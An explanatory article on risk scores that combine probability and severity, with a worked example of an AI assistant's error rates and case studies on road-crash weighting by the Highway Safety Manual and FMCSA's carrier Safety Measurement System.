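# Risk scores that combine probability and severity: flagging both frequent minor harms and rare severe ones

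## How one score can combine probability and severity

A risk score combines the many ways an activity can go wrong into one number that people can rank, compare or check against a limit. A common kind multiplies how often each harm happens by how severe one occurrence is, then adds up the products. This method is attractive because both frequent minor harms and rare severe ones can raise the score. Such scores are used or proposed in road safety, truck inspection, industrial safety, AI regulation and the monitoring of deployed AI systems.

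The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of "risk". One is the probability of an unwanted event. The other is the event's expectation value, which is its probability multiplied by some measure of its severity, often the number of people killed. Only the expectation value gives a score that depends on both probability and severity.

### The terms and the formula

The Society for Risk Analysis (2018), a professional body for risk researchers, defines frequency in its glossary as the number of events per unit of something, usually time, and probability as a measure of uncertainty, variation or belief that follows the rules of probability calculus. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) distinguishes the two more sharply, treating frequency as the outcome of repeated trials, which someone could count at least in principle, and probability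 as a degree of confidence. If an AI assistant gets something wrong in 1 of 100 conversations, that rate is a frequency. A 30% chance that next month's update will make the assistant worse is a probability, because that update happens only once.

Exposure links probability to frequency. The glossary defines it as being subject to a source of risk, but calculating a score requires counting the occasions on which harm could occur, such as conversations, miles driven or years of plant operation. The probability of harm per occasion multiplied by the exposure gives the expected frequency. A score can include exposure, as the glossary's expected number of deaths in a year does, or divide it out, as the expected number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure does. If a plant doubles its working hours without becoming more dangerous per hour, its yearly figure doubles and its hourly figure stays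 the same.

Severity is the magnitude of one occurrence of a harm. Multiplying by it makes sense only on a scale where twice the number means twice as bad, as with money or, more contentiously, deaths. The score is then the expected loss:

expected loss = f₁ × s₁ + f₂ × s₂ + … + fₙ × sₙ

Here fᵢ is the frequency of harm i and sᵢ is its severity. The units of frequency and severity determine the unit of the result. In TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, combining yearly probabilities with damage in euros gives a risk in euros per year.

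### An assistant with a million conversations a month

Suppose an assistant holds 1,000,000 conversations a month. It makes a minor error, such as giving a wrong opening time, in 1 of every 100 conversations, and fails severely in 1 of every 1,000,000. Its operator assigns a severity of 1 to each minor error and 10,000 to each severe failure.

| Harm | Rate per conversation | Expected number a month | Severity | Expected loss a month |
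|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor error | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Severe failure | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | | | | 20,000 |

An operator who investigates any harm with an expected loss above 5,000 a month will investigate both. Ranking harms by frequency alone would put the severe failure at the bottom, with one case against ten thousand minor errors, while ranking by severity alone would put the minor errors near the bottom, although they cause users just as much harm over the month.

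People sometimes mistakenly judge risks by how alarming they seem. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) describes a study of severe anaesthesia accidents, meaning those causing brain damage or death, which occurred in about 1 in 10,000 operations. Hospitals had worried most about anaesthetists who abused drugs or alcohol. In the analysis, distraction and incompetence, sometimes among well-regarded practitioners, contributed more to patients' risk, and formal recertification would cut that risk by 23 to 29%. Because the harm was equally severe whatever the cause, the ranking of causes depended on how often each led to an accident.

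The result in this example depends heavily on the severity of 10,000 assigned to the severe failure. At a severity of 4,000, the failure would fall below the threshold, and at 100,000 it would make up about nine tenths of the total. The operator can't determine from the monthly counts which of these values is right.

Most months would also look different from the table. If severe failures occur independently, about 37% of months have none, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. The severe row is therefore 0 in some months and 10,000, 20,000 or more in others, while the minor errors stay between roughly 9,800 and 10,200 in nineteen months out of twenty. The Society for Risk Analysis cautions that expected consequences can be informative for large populations and for individual risk, "but not otherwise". A million conversations is a large population for studying minor errors, but it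 produces only one severe failure on average.

### What the single number leaves out

Kaplan and Garrick object to the phrase "probability times consequence". They say a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario forms a triplet with its likelihood and consequence, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. They object to multiplying because it equates a rare disaster with a common nuisance, which are "clearly not the same thing at all".

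A second assistant, B, shows what they mean. It never fails severely but makes minor errors in 2 of 100 conversations, so its expected loss is 20,000 a month, the same as that of A, the assistant in the table. Kaplan and Garrick would order the scenarios by damage and plot the probability of suffering at least each level of damage. For A, the chance that a conversation causes a loss of at least 1 unit is about 1 in 100, and the chance of a loss of 10,000 is 1 in a million. For B, the chances are 2 in 100 and zero. The two curves differ but have the same average, which is the expected loss. TU Delft makes the same complaint about the single value and recommends presenting such a risk curve alongside it, a practice that began in the nuclear industry in the 1960s.

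A single curve leaves out the uncertainty in the frequencies themselves. If the operator of assistant A knows only that one severe failure occurred in one month, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 40 million conversations to about 1 in 180,000. The corresponding expected loss from severe failures ranges from about 250 to about 56,000 units a month. Kaplan and Garrick represent this uncertainty with a family of curves, each with a stated degree of confidence. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) calls the underlying idea of assigning probabilities to possible frequencies the most general and useful way to express likelihood.

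A plain sum assigns zero risk to any harm that nobody has listed. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents, argued that no list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a category called "other" and estimating its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened so far. This is a reasonable way to bound the frequency, but the severity of an accident that nobody has imagined remains a guess.

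An alarm has to compare a number with a limit, so someone must eventually reduce the curves to one. Kaplan and Garrick accept that this is possible but urge caution because it discards so much information. Much of that loss can be avoided in practice. The table above keeps the scenario, frequency and severity for every row, so an operator who applies the threshold row by row still knows which harm triggered the alarm. Their objection applies mainly to reporting the 20,000 and discarding the rows.

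### Expected value and expected utility

Paté-Cornell calls the expected value a "simple but insufficient" definition of risk for a different reason. It serves a decision maker who cares about average losses, but not a risk-averse one, who gives the extremes more weight than the average does. The usual remedy is expected utility. To calculate it, one assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the decision maker minds it (its disutility, where the outcomes are losses) and averages those numbers. A risk-averse person minds an extra unit of loss more when losses are already high. A risk-indifferent person minds it equally at every level of loss, so expected utility and expected value rank all options the same way for that person. Paté-Cornell adds that no attitude to risk is right or wrong, since it depends only on preferences.

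Under this treatment, assistants A and B get different scores even though their expected loss is the same. Suppose the operator's disutility is the square of the month's loss, so that a month costing 30,000 is nine times as bad as one costing 10,000. B costs close to 20,000 every month, which gives a disutility of about 400 million. A costs about 10,000 in some months, 20,000 or 30,000 in others and occasionally more, so its disutility averages about 500 million, a quarter more than B's.

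The operator in this calculation wants to avoid bad months, which is slightly different from wanting to avoid severe failures. Ten thousand minor errors and one severe failure add the same amount to the month's loss, so squaring that loss treats them alike. Someone who thinks the severe failure is worse than the ten thousand minor errors has to give it a higher severity score before the loss is squared.

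Severity also needs a zero point, and the choice of zero point can reverse a ranking. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) measure harm as a shortfall from a default level of wellbeing. In one of their examples, a patient can take medication, which keeps her stable at half the value of full health, or have surgery, which either cures her completely or, with a small probability p, kills her. Measured from full health, the medication does a certain harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of p, so surgery looks better whenever p is below one half. If she has long been used to life on the medication, half of full health becomes the default. The medication then does no harm and the surgery an expected harm of 0.5p, so medication now looks better, although no outcome or probability has changed. An assistant's operator must likewise choose whether to measure a bad answer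 against a perfect one or against what the user would have found without help.

### Other ways of aggregating

Slides on the concept of risk from KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, list among the "myths of risk" the belief that probability-weighted averages are the way to judge how severe risks are. Beckers and colleagues discuss an argument by the philosopher Alastair Norcross that gives one reason to doubt this belief. If a moderate headache has any severity at all, then some number of headaches adds up to more harm than a premature death, but most people refuse to accept that any number does. The argument is a strong objection to a rule that decides whom to save, but a weaker one to a rule that decides what an engineer should look at, because overrating the headaches there only wastes some attention.

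An aggregation rule turns many probabilities and severities into one score or one decision, and the plain sum has a number of rivals:

- Power weighting raises severity to an exponent above 1 before the summing, so that large harms count more than in proportion.
- A tail average is the mean loss in the worst few per cent of cases.
- A severity gate flags any harm above a set severity before anyone weighs its probability, much as the five industries that Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, surveyed all pair probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events.
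- Probability weighting replaces each probability with a figure closer to how people react to it, which may be zero for the familiar danger of a fatal crash and far too high for terrorism just after an attack.
- Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad and ignores how probable that outcome is.
- Minimax regret picks the option that, at worst, falls least short of what would have been the best choice.
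- Some definitions of risk from the social sciences add the variance of the consequences to their expected value, which penalises unpredictability as such.
- A group penalty, which Beckers and colleagues propose, adds a fixed amount when the average harm to an identifiable group exceeds the population's average by a set margin.

Several of these methods need more information than the sum does. A tail average requires a distribution of losses, and a group penalty requires records of who suffered them. Maximin needs no probabilities, which helps when nobody can estimate them, but it would give the operator of assistant A no information about the ten thousand minor errors.

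### Weights that value harm and weights that detect change

In the assistant example, the severities are valuation weights, which measure how much each harm matters. Someone who monitors a system over time may want weights for another purpose, to learn as early as possible that the underlying risk has risen. A detection weight measures how much evidence an event provides of such a rise.

A near miss does little or no damage, so its valuation weight is close to zero, but it can be important evidence of risk. Several near misses preceded the 2010 blowout of BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico. By Paté-Cornell's account, the crew ignored them, hoping that since the well had not yet failed, it would not fail on their watch. Those near misses deserved a great deal of attention as evidence about the well. Frequent minor events can also serve as evidence if their rate rises along with the risk of a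 severe one, and they are then called precursors.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the detection weight a definite meaning. Kaplan and Garrick use it to estimate how often a turbine at a particular plant shuts down, starting with experience at similar plants and adjusting for the shutdowns seen at this one. By the same logic, an event is evidence of a raised risk to the extent that it is more probable if the risk has risen than if it has not. Suppose a faulty update doubles both of assistant A's error rates. Each kind of event is then twice as probable as before, so one minor error is as strong a sign of trouble as one severe failure, although their valuation weights differ by a factor of 10,000. Minor errors are also far more common. They rise from about 10,000 a month to about 20,000, which is too large an increase to be due to chance,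 whereas two or more severe failures occur in about a quarter of months even at the old rate.

Paté-Cornell insists that analysts separate facts from preferences by estimating a risk before considering anyone's attitude to it. Detection weights belong with the facts because they are claims about which events become more common as danger grows, and accident records can prove them wrong. Valuation weights express preferences, so people can dispute them, and surveys or court awards may inform them, but no record can refute them. An operator who raises the severity of near misses to make the alarm more sensitive may well get an earlier alarm, but the total on the dashboard is then no longer an estimate of loss.

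## Road safety: weighting crashes by what they cost

A road agency looks after thousands of intersections and stretches of road and can afford to rebuild only a few of them each year. It first ranks sites across the whole network using a statistical check called network screening, then sends engineers to study those at the top of the list. A plain count of crashes gives a minor collision the same weight as a fatal one, and a count of deaths is zero at most sites in any three-year period.

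The *Highway Safety Manual* (2009), a handbook for American state highway agencies, describes a score that converts every crash into the number of "equivalent property-damage-only" crashes, meaning the number of crashes without injuries that would cost society the same amount:

weight of a class = average cost of a crash in that class ÷ average cost of a damage-only crash

score of a site = sum over classes of (weight × number of crashes observed)

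This is the expected-loss formula, except that the agency doesn't know how many crashes to expect at a site, so it uses the number that happened to occur there.

### From crash costs to weights

Police reports usually sort crashes into five classes by the worst injury anyone suffered: fatal, serious, minor, possible, or none. Each crash counts once no matter how many people it hurts, so a crash that kills five people gets the same weight as one that kills a single person.

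*Crash Costs for Highway Safety Analysis* (Harmon, Bahar and Gross, 2018), a guide for the Federal Highway Administration, recommends a national cost for each class, in 2016 dollars. The total cost includes economic costs, such as medical bills, lost work and damaged vehicles, and a dollar value for lost life and health. The table shows the weights based on the total cost and on the economic costs alone.

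| Class of crash | Total cost | Weight | Economic cost only | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | $11,295,400 | 949 | $1,723,000 | 145 |
| Serious injury | $655,000 | 55 | $130,100 | 11 |
| Minor injury | $198,500 | 17 | $53,700 | 4.5 |
| Possible injury | $125,600 | 11 | $42,500 | 3.6 |
| Damage only | $11,900 | 1 | $11,900 | 1 |

About 85% of the cost of a fatal crash is therefore the price put on life and health. That price comes from the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, for example when they buy safer equipment. The US Department of Transportation set it at $9.6 million in 2016 and told analysts to test their results with values from $5.4 million to $13.4 million. The weight of 949 therefore depends on a valuation with a wide margin of uncertainty. Harmon and colleagues still advise agencies to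 use the total cost, and they are surely right, since the economic part of a death's cost is mainly lost wages and hospital bills.

States don't all follow them. When the Federal Highway Administration surveyed its state offices in 2017, 61% of responding states used total costs and 21% used only economic costs. Among the 33 states that reported costs per crash, the cost of a fatal crash ranged from $190,200 to $10.1 million.

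The national figures date from 2018 and had not been revised when the North Carolina Department of Transportation (NCDOT) published its *2024 Standardized Crash Cost Estimates for North Carolina*. NCDOT adjusts them for prices, incomes and the state's own injury records, and puts a fatal crash at $12,894,000 and a damage-only crash at $15,100. The Massachusetts Department of Transportation uses $19,435,000 and $20,900, also in 2024 dollars. Although the dollar amounts differ considerably, the fatal weights, 854 and 930, remain close to the national 949 because inflation raises both costs in the ratio. Trucks and buses are an exception. *Crash Cost Methodology*, from the federal regulator of trucking and bus companies (FMCSA), gives $15,216,588 for a fatal crash and $49,261 for one without injuries, in 2023 dollars. The fatal weight is only about 309 because even a truck crash without injuries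 is expensive.

Oh, Washington and Lee (2010), in *PDO Crash Equivalency Factors for Solving the Crash Frequency-Severity Dilemma*, argue that costs are the most defensible and least arbitrary source of weights, although regulators of trucking companies have instead tested weights by whether they predict crashes. Oh and colleagues also use data from rural roads in Korea to show that cost weights reduce the error from unreported minor crashes, because those crashes add little to the weighted score. For example, if a site has 20 possible-injury and 40 damage-only crashes and half the damage-only crashes go unreported, a plain count loses a third of its total, while the weighted score loses 8%.

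### Two sites that change places

North Carolina has long used a much flatter scale. NCDOT's formula weights each fatal or disabling crash at 76.8, each crash with a lesser injury at 8.4 and each damage-only crash at 1. NCDOT took these weights from crash costs too, but last calibrated them in 1995. The formula puts fatal and disabling crashes in one class with one weight, which is called pooling.

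Suppose that over the same period site X has 1 fatal and 5 damage-only crashes, and site Y has 20 possible-injury and 40 damage-only crashes.

| Source of the weights | Fatal | Possible injury | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National total costs, 2016 | 949 | 10.6 | 954 | 251 |
| National economic costs, 2016 | 145 | 3.6 | 150 | 111 |
| North Carolina's formula, 1995 | 76.8 | 8.4 | 82 | 208 |
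| North Carolina's costs, 2024, pooled | 273 | 12.4 | 278 | 288 |

With the national weights, X looks nearly four times as bad as Y, but with North Carolina's formula, Y looks two and a half times as bad as X. If the other national weights stay fixed, Y ranks as worse than X once the weight for fatal crashes falls below about 246.

The last row helps separate two causes of the reversal. It applies the formula's classes to the state's 2024 costs, which are $4,129,000 for a severe crash (fatal or disabling) and $187,000 for a lesser-injury crash. The two sites then score almost the same. Without pooling, X would score 859 and Y 237 at 2024 costs. So pooling removes X's large lead, and the age of the coefficients accounts for most of Y's lead in the third row.

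Other states have used different methods. According to *Focusing on Crash Severity in HSIP Project Selection*, an undated note from the Federal Highway Administration, Maryland used weights of 15, 7, 4, 2 and 1, which would give Y a score of 80 and X a score of 20. Virginia ranked intersections by fatal and severe injuries alone, which would put X first and give Y a score of zero.

North Carolina also divides the score by the number of crashes to get a "severity index", the average weight of a crash at the site. X then ranks first again, at 13.6 against 3.5. Because the index is an average, it can fall when a site gets worse. For example, 50 more damage-only crashes at X would cut its index to 2.4. In NCDOT's *Safety Scores for Prioritization 3.0*, the index therefore makes up only half of an intersection's safety score, and the number of crashes the other half.

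### One fatal crash and the variance of the score

This doesn't establish whether X is the more dangerous site. One fatal crash may be due to bad design or bad luck, and weighting it heavily makes the score more sensitive to chance as well as to severity.

The size of the effect follows from a short derivation. If crashes occur independently at a steady average rate, the number in each class has a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, μ. Multiplying a count by a weight w multiplies its mean by w and its variance by w². Variances of independent counts add up, so

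expected score = sum of w × μ

variance of the score = sum of w² × μ

The table applies this, using the national weights, to a site where 0.2 fatal, 20 possible-injury and 40 damage-only crashes are expected in a study period.

| Class | Expected number | Part of expected score | Share | Part of variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 0.2 | 190 | 43% | 180,200 | 99% |
| Possible injury | 20 | 211 | 48% | 2,230 | 1% |
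| Damage only | 40 | 40 | 9% | 40 | under 0.1% |

Fatal crashes account for less than half of the site's score on average, but nearly all of its variance. The standard deviation is 427, almost as large as the expected score of 441, and the site rarely scores near 441. In 82% of periods it has no fatal crash and scores about 251, and in 16% it has one and scores about 1,200. An agency could easily mistake that jump for a sudden deterioration.

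It could then mistakenly credit whatever it had built there for the return to 251. The *Highway Safety Manual* calls this tendency regression to the mean: after a period with unusually many crashes, a site will probably have fewer in the next, even if nothing there has changed. The manual warns that large weights for fatal crashes can push sites with one fatal crash and little else above sites with many injuries. With North Carolina's 1995 weights, the same site would have an expected score of 223 and a standard deviation of only 51. That score is much steadier, but the weights value a death at less than a tenth of the national figure.

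### Pooling severe crashes

The argument for pooling fatal and serious crashes is that engineers can learn a lot about a road from a severe crash, but much less from whether someone died in it. The manual notes that a fatal outcome often depends on factors outside the engineer's control. Several states in the federal survey also cited research suggesting that small differences in circumstances separate a fatal crash from a serious one.

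If that is right, the sensible weight for any severe crash is the average cost of severe crashes. North Carolina's 2024 costs imply that about 28% of its severe crashes are fatal, so the pooled weight is 0.28 × 854 + 0.72 × 50, or about 273. At a site with the usual 28% fatal share, pooling leaves the expected score unchanged and cuts the variance from severe crashes by about 63%.

The share of severe crashes that are fatal varies between sites. North Carolina's costs imply that about 43% of severe pedestrian crashes are fatal, against about 17% of severe crashes with animals. A single pooled weight will therefore undervalue crashes at a dangerous crossing and overvalue those on a road where drivers hit deer. MassDOT has calculated the average cost of a severe crash separately for different kinds of road, from about $2.2 million at four-way urban intersections with stop signs to $5.4 million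 on rural two-lane roads. An agency that pools severe crashes could remove much of this error by using separate averages like these.

Harmon and colleagues also object to pooling in cost-benefit analysis. Pooling lowers the weight of a fatal crash but raises the weight of a serious-injury crash, and serious-injury crashes are five to ten times as common. In North Carolina's 2024 figures, the fatal weight drops from 854 to 273 while the serious-injury weight rises from 50 to 273. This can greatly increase the total weight of a site with several serious injuries and no deaths. They accept pooled costs as a stopgap, provided that the agency calculates them from the mix of crashes in its own area rather than picking a number that feels less extreme.

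A related method weights crashes by type instead of by injury. The manual's "relative severity index" assigns $375,100 to a head-on crash away from intersections and $30,100 to a rear-end crash, in 2001 dollars. A head-on crash that everyone survives counts as much as one that kills the driver. This reduces the effect of luck further, but the agency loses any information the injuries gave about the site.

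### Shrinking towards similar sites

Harmon and colleagues prefer to keep the weights unchanged and improve the estimate of crash frequency. In their example, a site has one fatal crash in five years, or 0.2 a year. After the analyst accounts for similar sites, the expected frequency might be only 0.02 a year, so the raw record would overstate the cost of fatal crashes there by a factor of ten.

The method, called empirical Bayes, combines a site's own record with a prediction for sites like it. The prediction comes from a "safety performance function", a formula that statisticians fit to many similar sites and that estimates crashes from traffic volume and other features. Then

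estimate = w × predicted + (1 − w) × observed, where w = 1 ÷ (1 + k × predicted)

Here w is the weight given to the prediction, not the weight of a crash class. The overdispersion parameter k measures how much similar sites really differ. If they differ little, k is small and the estimate stays close to the prediction. The estimate stays closer to the site's own record when the predicted number of crashes is large, because the record is then more informative.

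One intersection in the manual's sample data had 34 crashes in three years, while the formula predicted 7.7. With k at 0.49, w is about 0.2 and the estimate is about 29 crashes, which is somewhat below the observed count but still far above the prediction.

The manual applies several screening methods to the same sample data, so their rankings can be compared. The table shows the sample's seven intersections with stop signs on the minor road. The manual's weights here are 542 for a fatal crash, 11 for any injury crash and 1 for a damage-only crash. Its pooled weight for fatal and injury crashes is 50.8. The pooled score in the middle, which is not in the manual, applies 50.8 to the raw counts.

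| Intersection | Fatal | Injury | Damage only | Plain score, 3 years | Pooled score, 3 years | Pooled with empirical Bayes, final year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 23 | 10 | 1,347 | 1,280 | 298 |
| 7 | 1 | 17 | 16 | 745 | 930 | 249 |
| 17 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 604 | 312 | 89 |
| 19 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 602 | 310 | 88 |
| 15 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 598 | 266 | 69 |
| 3 | 0 | 13 | 10 | 153 | 670 | 170 |
| 10 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 87 | 366 | 99 |

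Intersections 17, 19 and 15 each have one fatal crash and few injuries, and the plain score ranks them well above intersections 3 and 10, where nobody died. Pooling moves 3 and 10 ahead of all three. Adding empirical Bayes lowers every score by roughly 15 to 30% on a yearly basis but doesn't change the order. These are teaching data with no later crash records, so we can't check which ranking better identifies the sites where more people would be hurt.

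Empirical Bayes can also reorder sites without any pooling. Suppose that sites like X and Y average 0.1 fatal crashes per study period and that k is 1. Then w is about 0.91, and the estimated number of fatal crashes is 0.18 at X and 0.09 at Y. If a fatal crash keeps its full national weight of 949 damage-only crashes and the other crashes are left as observed, X scores about 178 and Y about 337, so Y now ranks first.

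The result depends on k. X returns to the top if k is above about 3.5, which would mean that the true fatal-crash rates of similar-looking sites have a standard deviation nearly twice their average. An agency can estimate k from its crash records only if it has enough comparable sites, and estimating it for fatal crashes alone may take many years of data. The manual's method avoids this by estimating fatal and injury crashes together, so even its empirical Bayes score relies on a pooled weight.

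## Truck and bus companies: weights tested by whether they predict crashes

Road agencies weight a crash by its cost, so their scores depend on the monetary value assigned to a death. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates US truck and bus companies, or "carriers". Because it wants to find the carriers that will crash more than others over the next couple of years, it can instead test its weights by ranking carriers and then counting their crashes.

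Its ranking tool, the Safety Measurement System, has been in use since December 2010. Officials use it to decide which carriers get a warning letter, extra inspections or an investigation. Most of the data come from about 3.5 million roadside inspections a year, in which inspectors record anything from a dead licence-plate lamp to a drunk driver. The rest come from crash reports.

The system relies on minor violations because crashes are rare. According to the National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), predicting each carrier's crashes directly isn't feasible, partly because so few occur in any given period. National figures in FMCSA's *New Prioritization Methodology* (2022) show about 5 crashes per 100 vehicles over two years, compared with nearly one inspection per vehicle. At those rates, a carrier with 20 trucks would expect one crash and about 19 inspections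 in two years. By chance alone, 26% of such carriers would have two or more crashes, while 14% of carriers the same size with twice the crash risk would have none.

### The formula

The system gives each carrier a crash score and several violation scores. FMCSA's *Crash Weighting Analysis* (2015) sets out the crash score:

crash score = sum over crashes of (severity weight × time weight) ÷ (average number of vehicles × utilization factor)

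The severity weight is 1 if a crash only required a vehicle to be towed and 2 if it injured or killed someone, plus 1 in either case if hazardous material escaped. The time weight is 3 for crashes in the latest six months, 2 for the six months before that and 1 for the year before that. Crashes more than two years old are not counted. The utilization factor adjusts the exposure measure for mileage, because a truck that drives further has more chances to crash.

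If a carrier's 40 tractor-trailers average 170,000 miles each, the factor is 1.6, so the fleet counts as 64 vehicles.

| Crash | Age | Severity weight | Time weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One death | 20 months | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| One injury | 8 months | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Tow-away | 3 months | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

The score is 9 ÷ 64, or 0.14. The recent tow-away counts for more than the older death. A crash from last season may well be better evidence of how the company operates today than one from the year before last, but this weighting would be absurd if it were meant to value harm.

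In the tables that the National Academies reproduce, the exposure factor drops back to 1 above 200,000 miles per vehicle. If the same trucks averaged 210,000 miles, the score would jump by 60% without another crash. FMCSA has since decided to move the limit to 250,000 miles, and its figures support the change. The 314 carriers between the two limits have 3.4 times the national crash rate per vehicle but also 3.6 times the inspection rate, as one would expect of trucks that are simply on the road more.

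The violation scores work in much the same way. The National Academies count about 900 types of violation in six categories, such as unsafe driving, working hours and vehicle maintenance. The system multiplies each violation by a severity weight from 1 to 10 and a time weight, then divides the total by a measure of exposure. That measure is the adjusted number of vehicles for unsafe driving and the number of relevant inspections for some other categories. The name "severity weight" is misleading, because FMCSA gave higher weights to violations more strongly related to crash risk. The weights are therefore closer to measures of how well a violation predicts crashes than to measures of harm.

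Finally, the system ranks each carrier against others with a similar number of inspections or crashes and flags those above a threshold. The threshold for an ordinary freight carrier's crash score is the 65th percentile. Only about 200,000 of some 550,000 active carriers have enough data for a ranking, but those carriers own 80% of vehicles and are involved in over 90% of crashes.

### Weighting crashes by who caused them

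Carriers objected that the crash score counts every crash, including those that other drivers cause. For the 2015 analysis, FMCSA had reviewers read 10,892 police reports, nearly all on fatal crashes, and identify the immediate failure that made each crash unavoidable. They attributed it to the truck or bus or its driver for 36% of the commercial vehicles involved, and to someone or something else for 61%. The remaining cases were unclear.

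The agency compared the existing weights with two alternatives. One dropped crashes not attributed to the carrier and added 1 to the weight of those that were. The other kept all crashes, adding 3 to the weight of those attributed to the carrier and subtracting 0.5 from the weight of the rest, so a fatal crash counted 5 if it was attributed to the carrier and 1.5 otherwise. For the analysis of all crashes, the agency also treated 34,385 single-vehicle crashes as the carrier's responsibility without reading the reports.

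To test the weights, FMCSA scored carriers on their crashes in 2009 and 2010, then counted the flagged carriers' crashes from January 2011 to June 2012. Better weights should flag carriers that crash more in the later period. FMCSA ran the test on 12,640 carriers, scoring them on all crashes, and again on 1,912 carriers, scoring them only on fatal crashes. The table shows all later reportable crashes per 100 vehicles, adjusted for mileage. "Straight" carriers run a substantial share of single-unit trucks, and "combination" carriers run mostly tractor-trailers or coaches.

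| Weights | All crashes, straight | All crashes, combination | Fatal only, straight | Fatal only, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 2.99 | 7.02 | 3.41 | 6.66 |
| Drop unattributed, add 1 to attributed | 2.95 | 7.01 | 3.58 | 6.78 |
| Subtract 0.5 from unattributed, add 3 to attributed | 3.01 | 6.99 | 3.40 | 6.72 |

The new weights made almost no difference when the analysis included all crashes. When it included only fatal crashes, dropping the unattributed ones raised the flagged carriers' later crash rate by 5.0% for straight carriers and 1.8% for combination carriers. But it also cut the number of flagged straight carriers from 106 to 57 and flagged combination carriers from 309 to 164, and FMCSA warned that results for groups this small vary a good deal by chance.

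The agency concluded that weighting crashes by the carrier's role did not consistently improve the score, though it called its findings informative rather than definitive. Reviewing police reports nationwide would also cost between $3.9 million and $11.2 million a year. With appeals, some reviews could take longer than the two years that a crash counts toward the score.

That seems a fair reason not to build the programme, but it's weak evidence that fault is irrelevant. Fewer than 20% of the crashes in the larger test had any attribution, so the new weights removed at most 4.5% of the flagged carriers from the list. Even if their replacements had crashed twice as often, the group's average crash rate would have risen by only 4 or 5%, assuming fleets of similar size. The test also counted later crashes that other drivers caused, because FMCSA had too few attributed crashes to separate them.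 A carrier that stopped causing crashes could therefore still have a poor record.

The existing crash score was already useful. In an earlier test that FMCSA cites, the carriers it flagged later had a crash rate 85% above the national average.

### From ten violation weights to two

The National Academies and people in the industry argued that the violation weights, which run from 1 to 10, relied too much on expert opinion. GAO, Congress's auditor, wrote in *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* that a data-driven approach held promise but that a revised method would direct interventions better.

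The academies recommended item response theory, a statistical model for scoring tests. It treats each violation like an exam question and estimates from the data how strongly that violation indicates a hidden trait, which here is how safely a carrier operates. FMCSA finished studying the idea in 2019 and rejected it. In its 2024 notice announcing the new method, *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)*, the agency cites the model's complexity and its failure to identify the right carriers accurately.

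It chose a much simpler scheme, in which a violation gets a weight of 2 if it is bad enough for an inspector to order the vehicle or driver off the road, and 1 otherwise. For unsafe driving, offences that can disqualify a driver, such as reckless driving or texting at the wheel, get a 2. The higher weight won't be rare, since FreightWaves' *13,273 Trucks Got Parked During Blitz Week* (2026) reports that inspectors took vehicles off the road in about a third of 38,926 inspections during one enforcement week in May 2026.

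FMCSA also merged 973 violations into 116 groups and counts each group at most once per inspection. Previously, an inspector who found bad brakes could write one general violation or several specific ones, and the carrier's score depended on that choice. The list of codes has kept growing. FMCSA's *SMS Whats Changing*, a summary of the approved changes, refers to more than 2,000 codes in about 100 groups.

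FMCSA tested three simple schemes on data up to September 2018 and counted crashes over the next two years. When every violation had a weight of 1, the flagged carriers had 6.71 crashes per 100 vehicles. The rate among flagged carriers was 6.74 when violations were grouped, and 6.95 when the worst ones were also given a weight of 2. The test did not include the old scale of 1 to 10, so it can't establish that a scale with two values predicts crashes better than one with ten. FMCSA's figures for the whole method at several stages come closer to answering that question.

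| Version of the method | Later crashes per 100 vehicles of flagged carriers |
|---|---|
| Existing method, with weights of 1 to 10 | 7.08 |
| New categories, grouped violations and weights of 1 or 2 | 7.18 |
| The same, with smoother percentiles | 7.23 |
| Before the change in thresholds | 7.19 |
| After the change in thresholds | 7.77 |

Two weights therefore do about as well as ten, at least when the agency changes the categories and groups at the same time. Most of the 10% gain that FMCSA advertises comes from raising the thresholds in two categories that predict crashes poorly, which removed 463 carriers with a crash rate of just 4.15. To shift the average that far, those carriers must run about a sixth of the flagged group's vehicles.

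Several trade bodies told FMCSA that a scale with only two values would make it hard to distinguish minor violations from serious ones. The American Bus Association feared that the scale would hide how strongly a violation relates to safety. Two other respondents wanted a weight of zero, or at least a lower level, for paperwork errors that don't contribute to crashes. FMCSA replied that badly run carriers show patterns of violations regardless of how serious each one is, and that recording a violation matters more than weighting it precisely.

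The reply fits the results as a claim about how many crashes a carrier will have. But the test counts every later crash equally, whether a vehicle was towed or several people died. Failing to wear a seat belt, for example, probably makes a crash much more likely to be fatal but hardly more likely to happen. A weight chosen to predict the number of crashes will not reflect that added danger, although FMCSA says the original weights were meant to reflect consequences as well as frequency.

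The November 2024 notice left the new method's launch date to a later announcement. In May 2026 the trade publication FreightWaves was still telling carriers to watch their monthly "BASIC" scores, a term the new method replaces with "compliance categories". This suggests the old method was still in use, although FreightWaves may have kept the familiar name.

### Do minor events foretell severe ones?

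The system depends on minor violations being precursors of crashes. The best-known version of this idea is the accident triangle of Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he proposed that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. He thought these accidents had common causes and that how badly each one ended was largely a matter of luck. If so, a company that prevents the minor accidents will also prevent the major ones.

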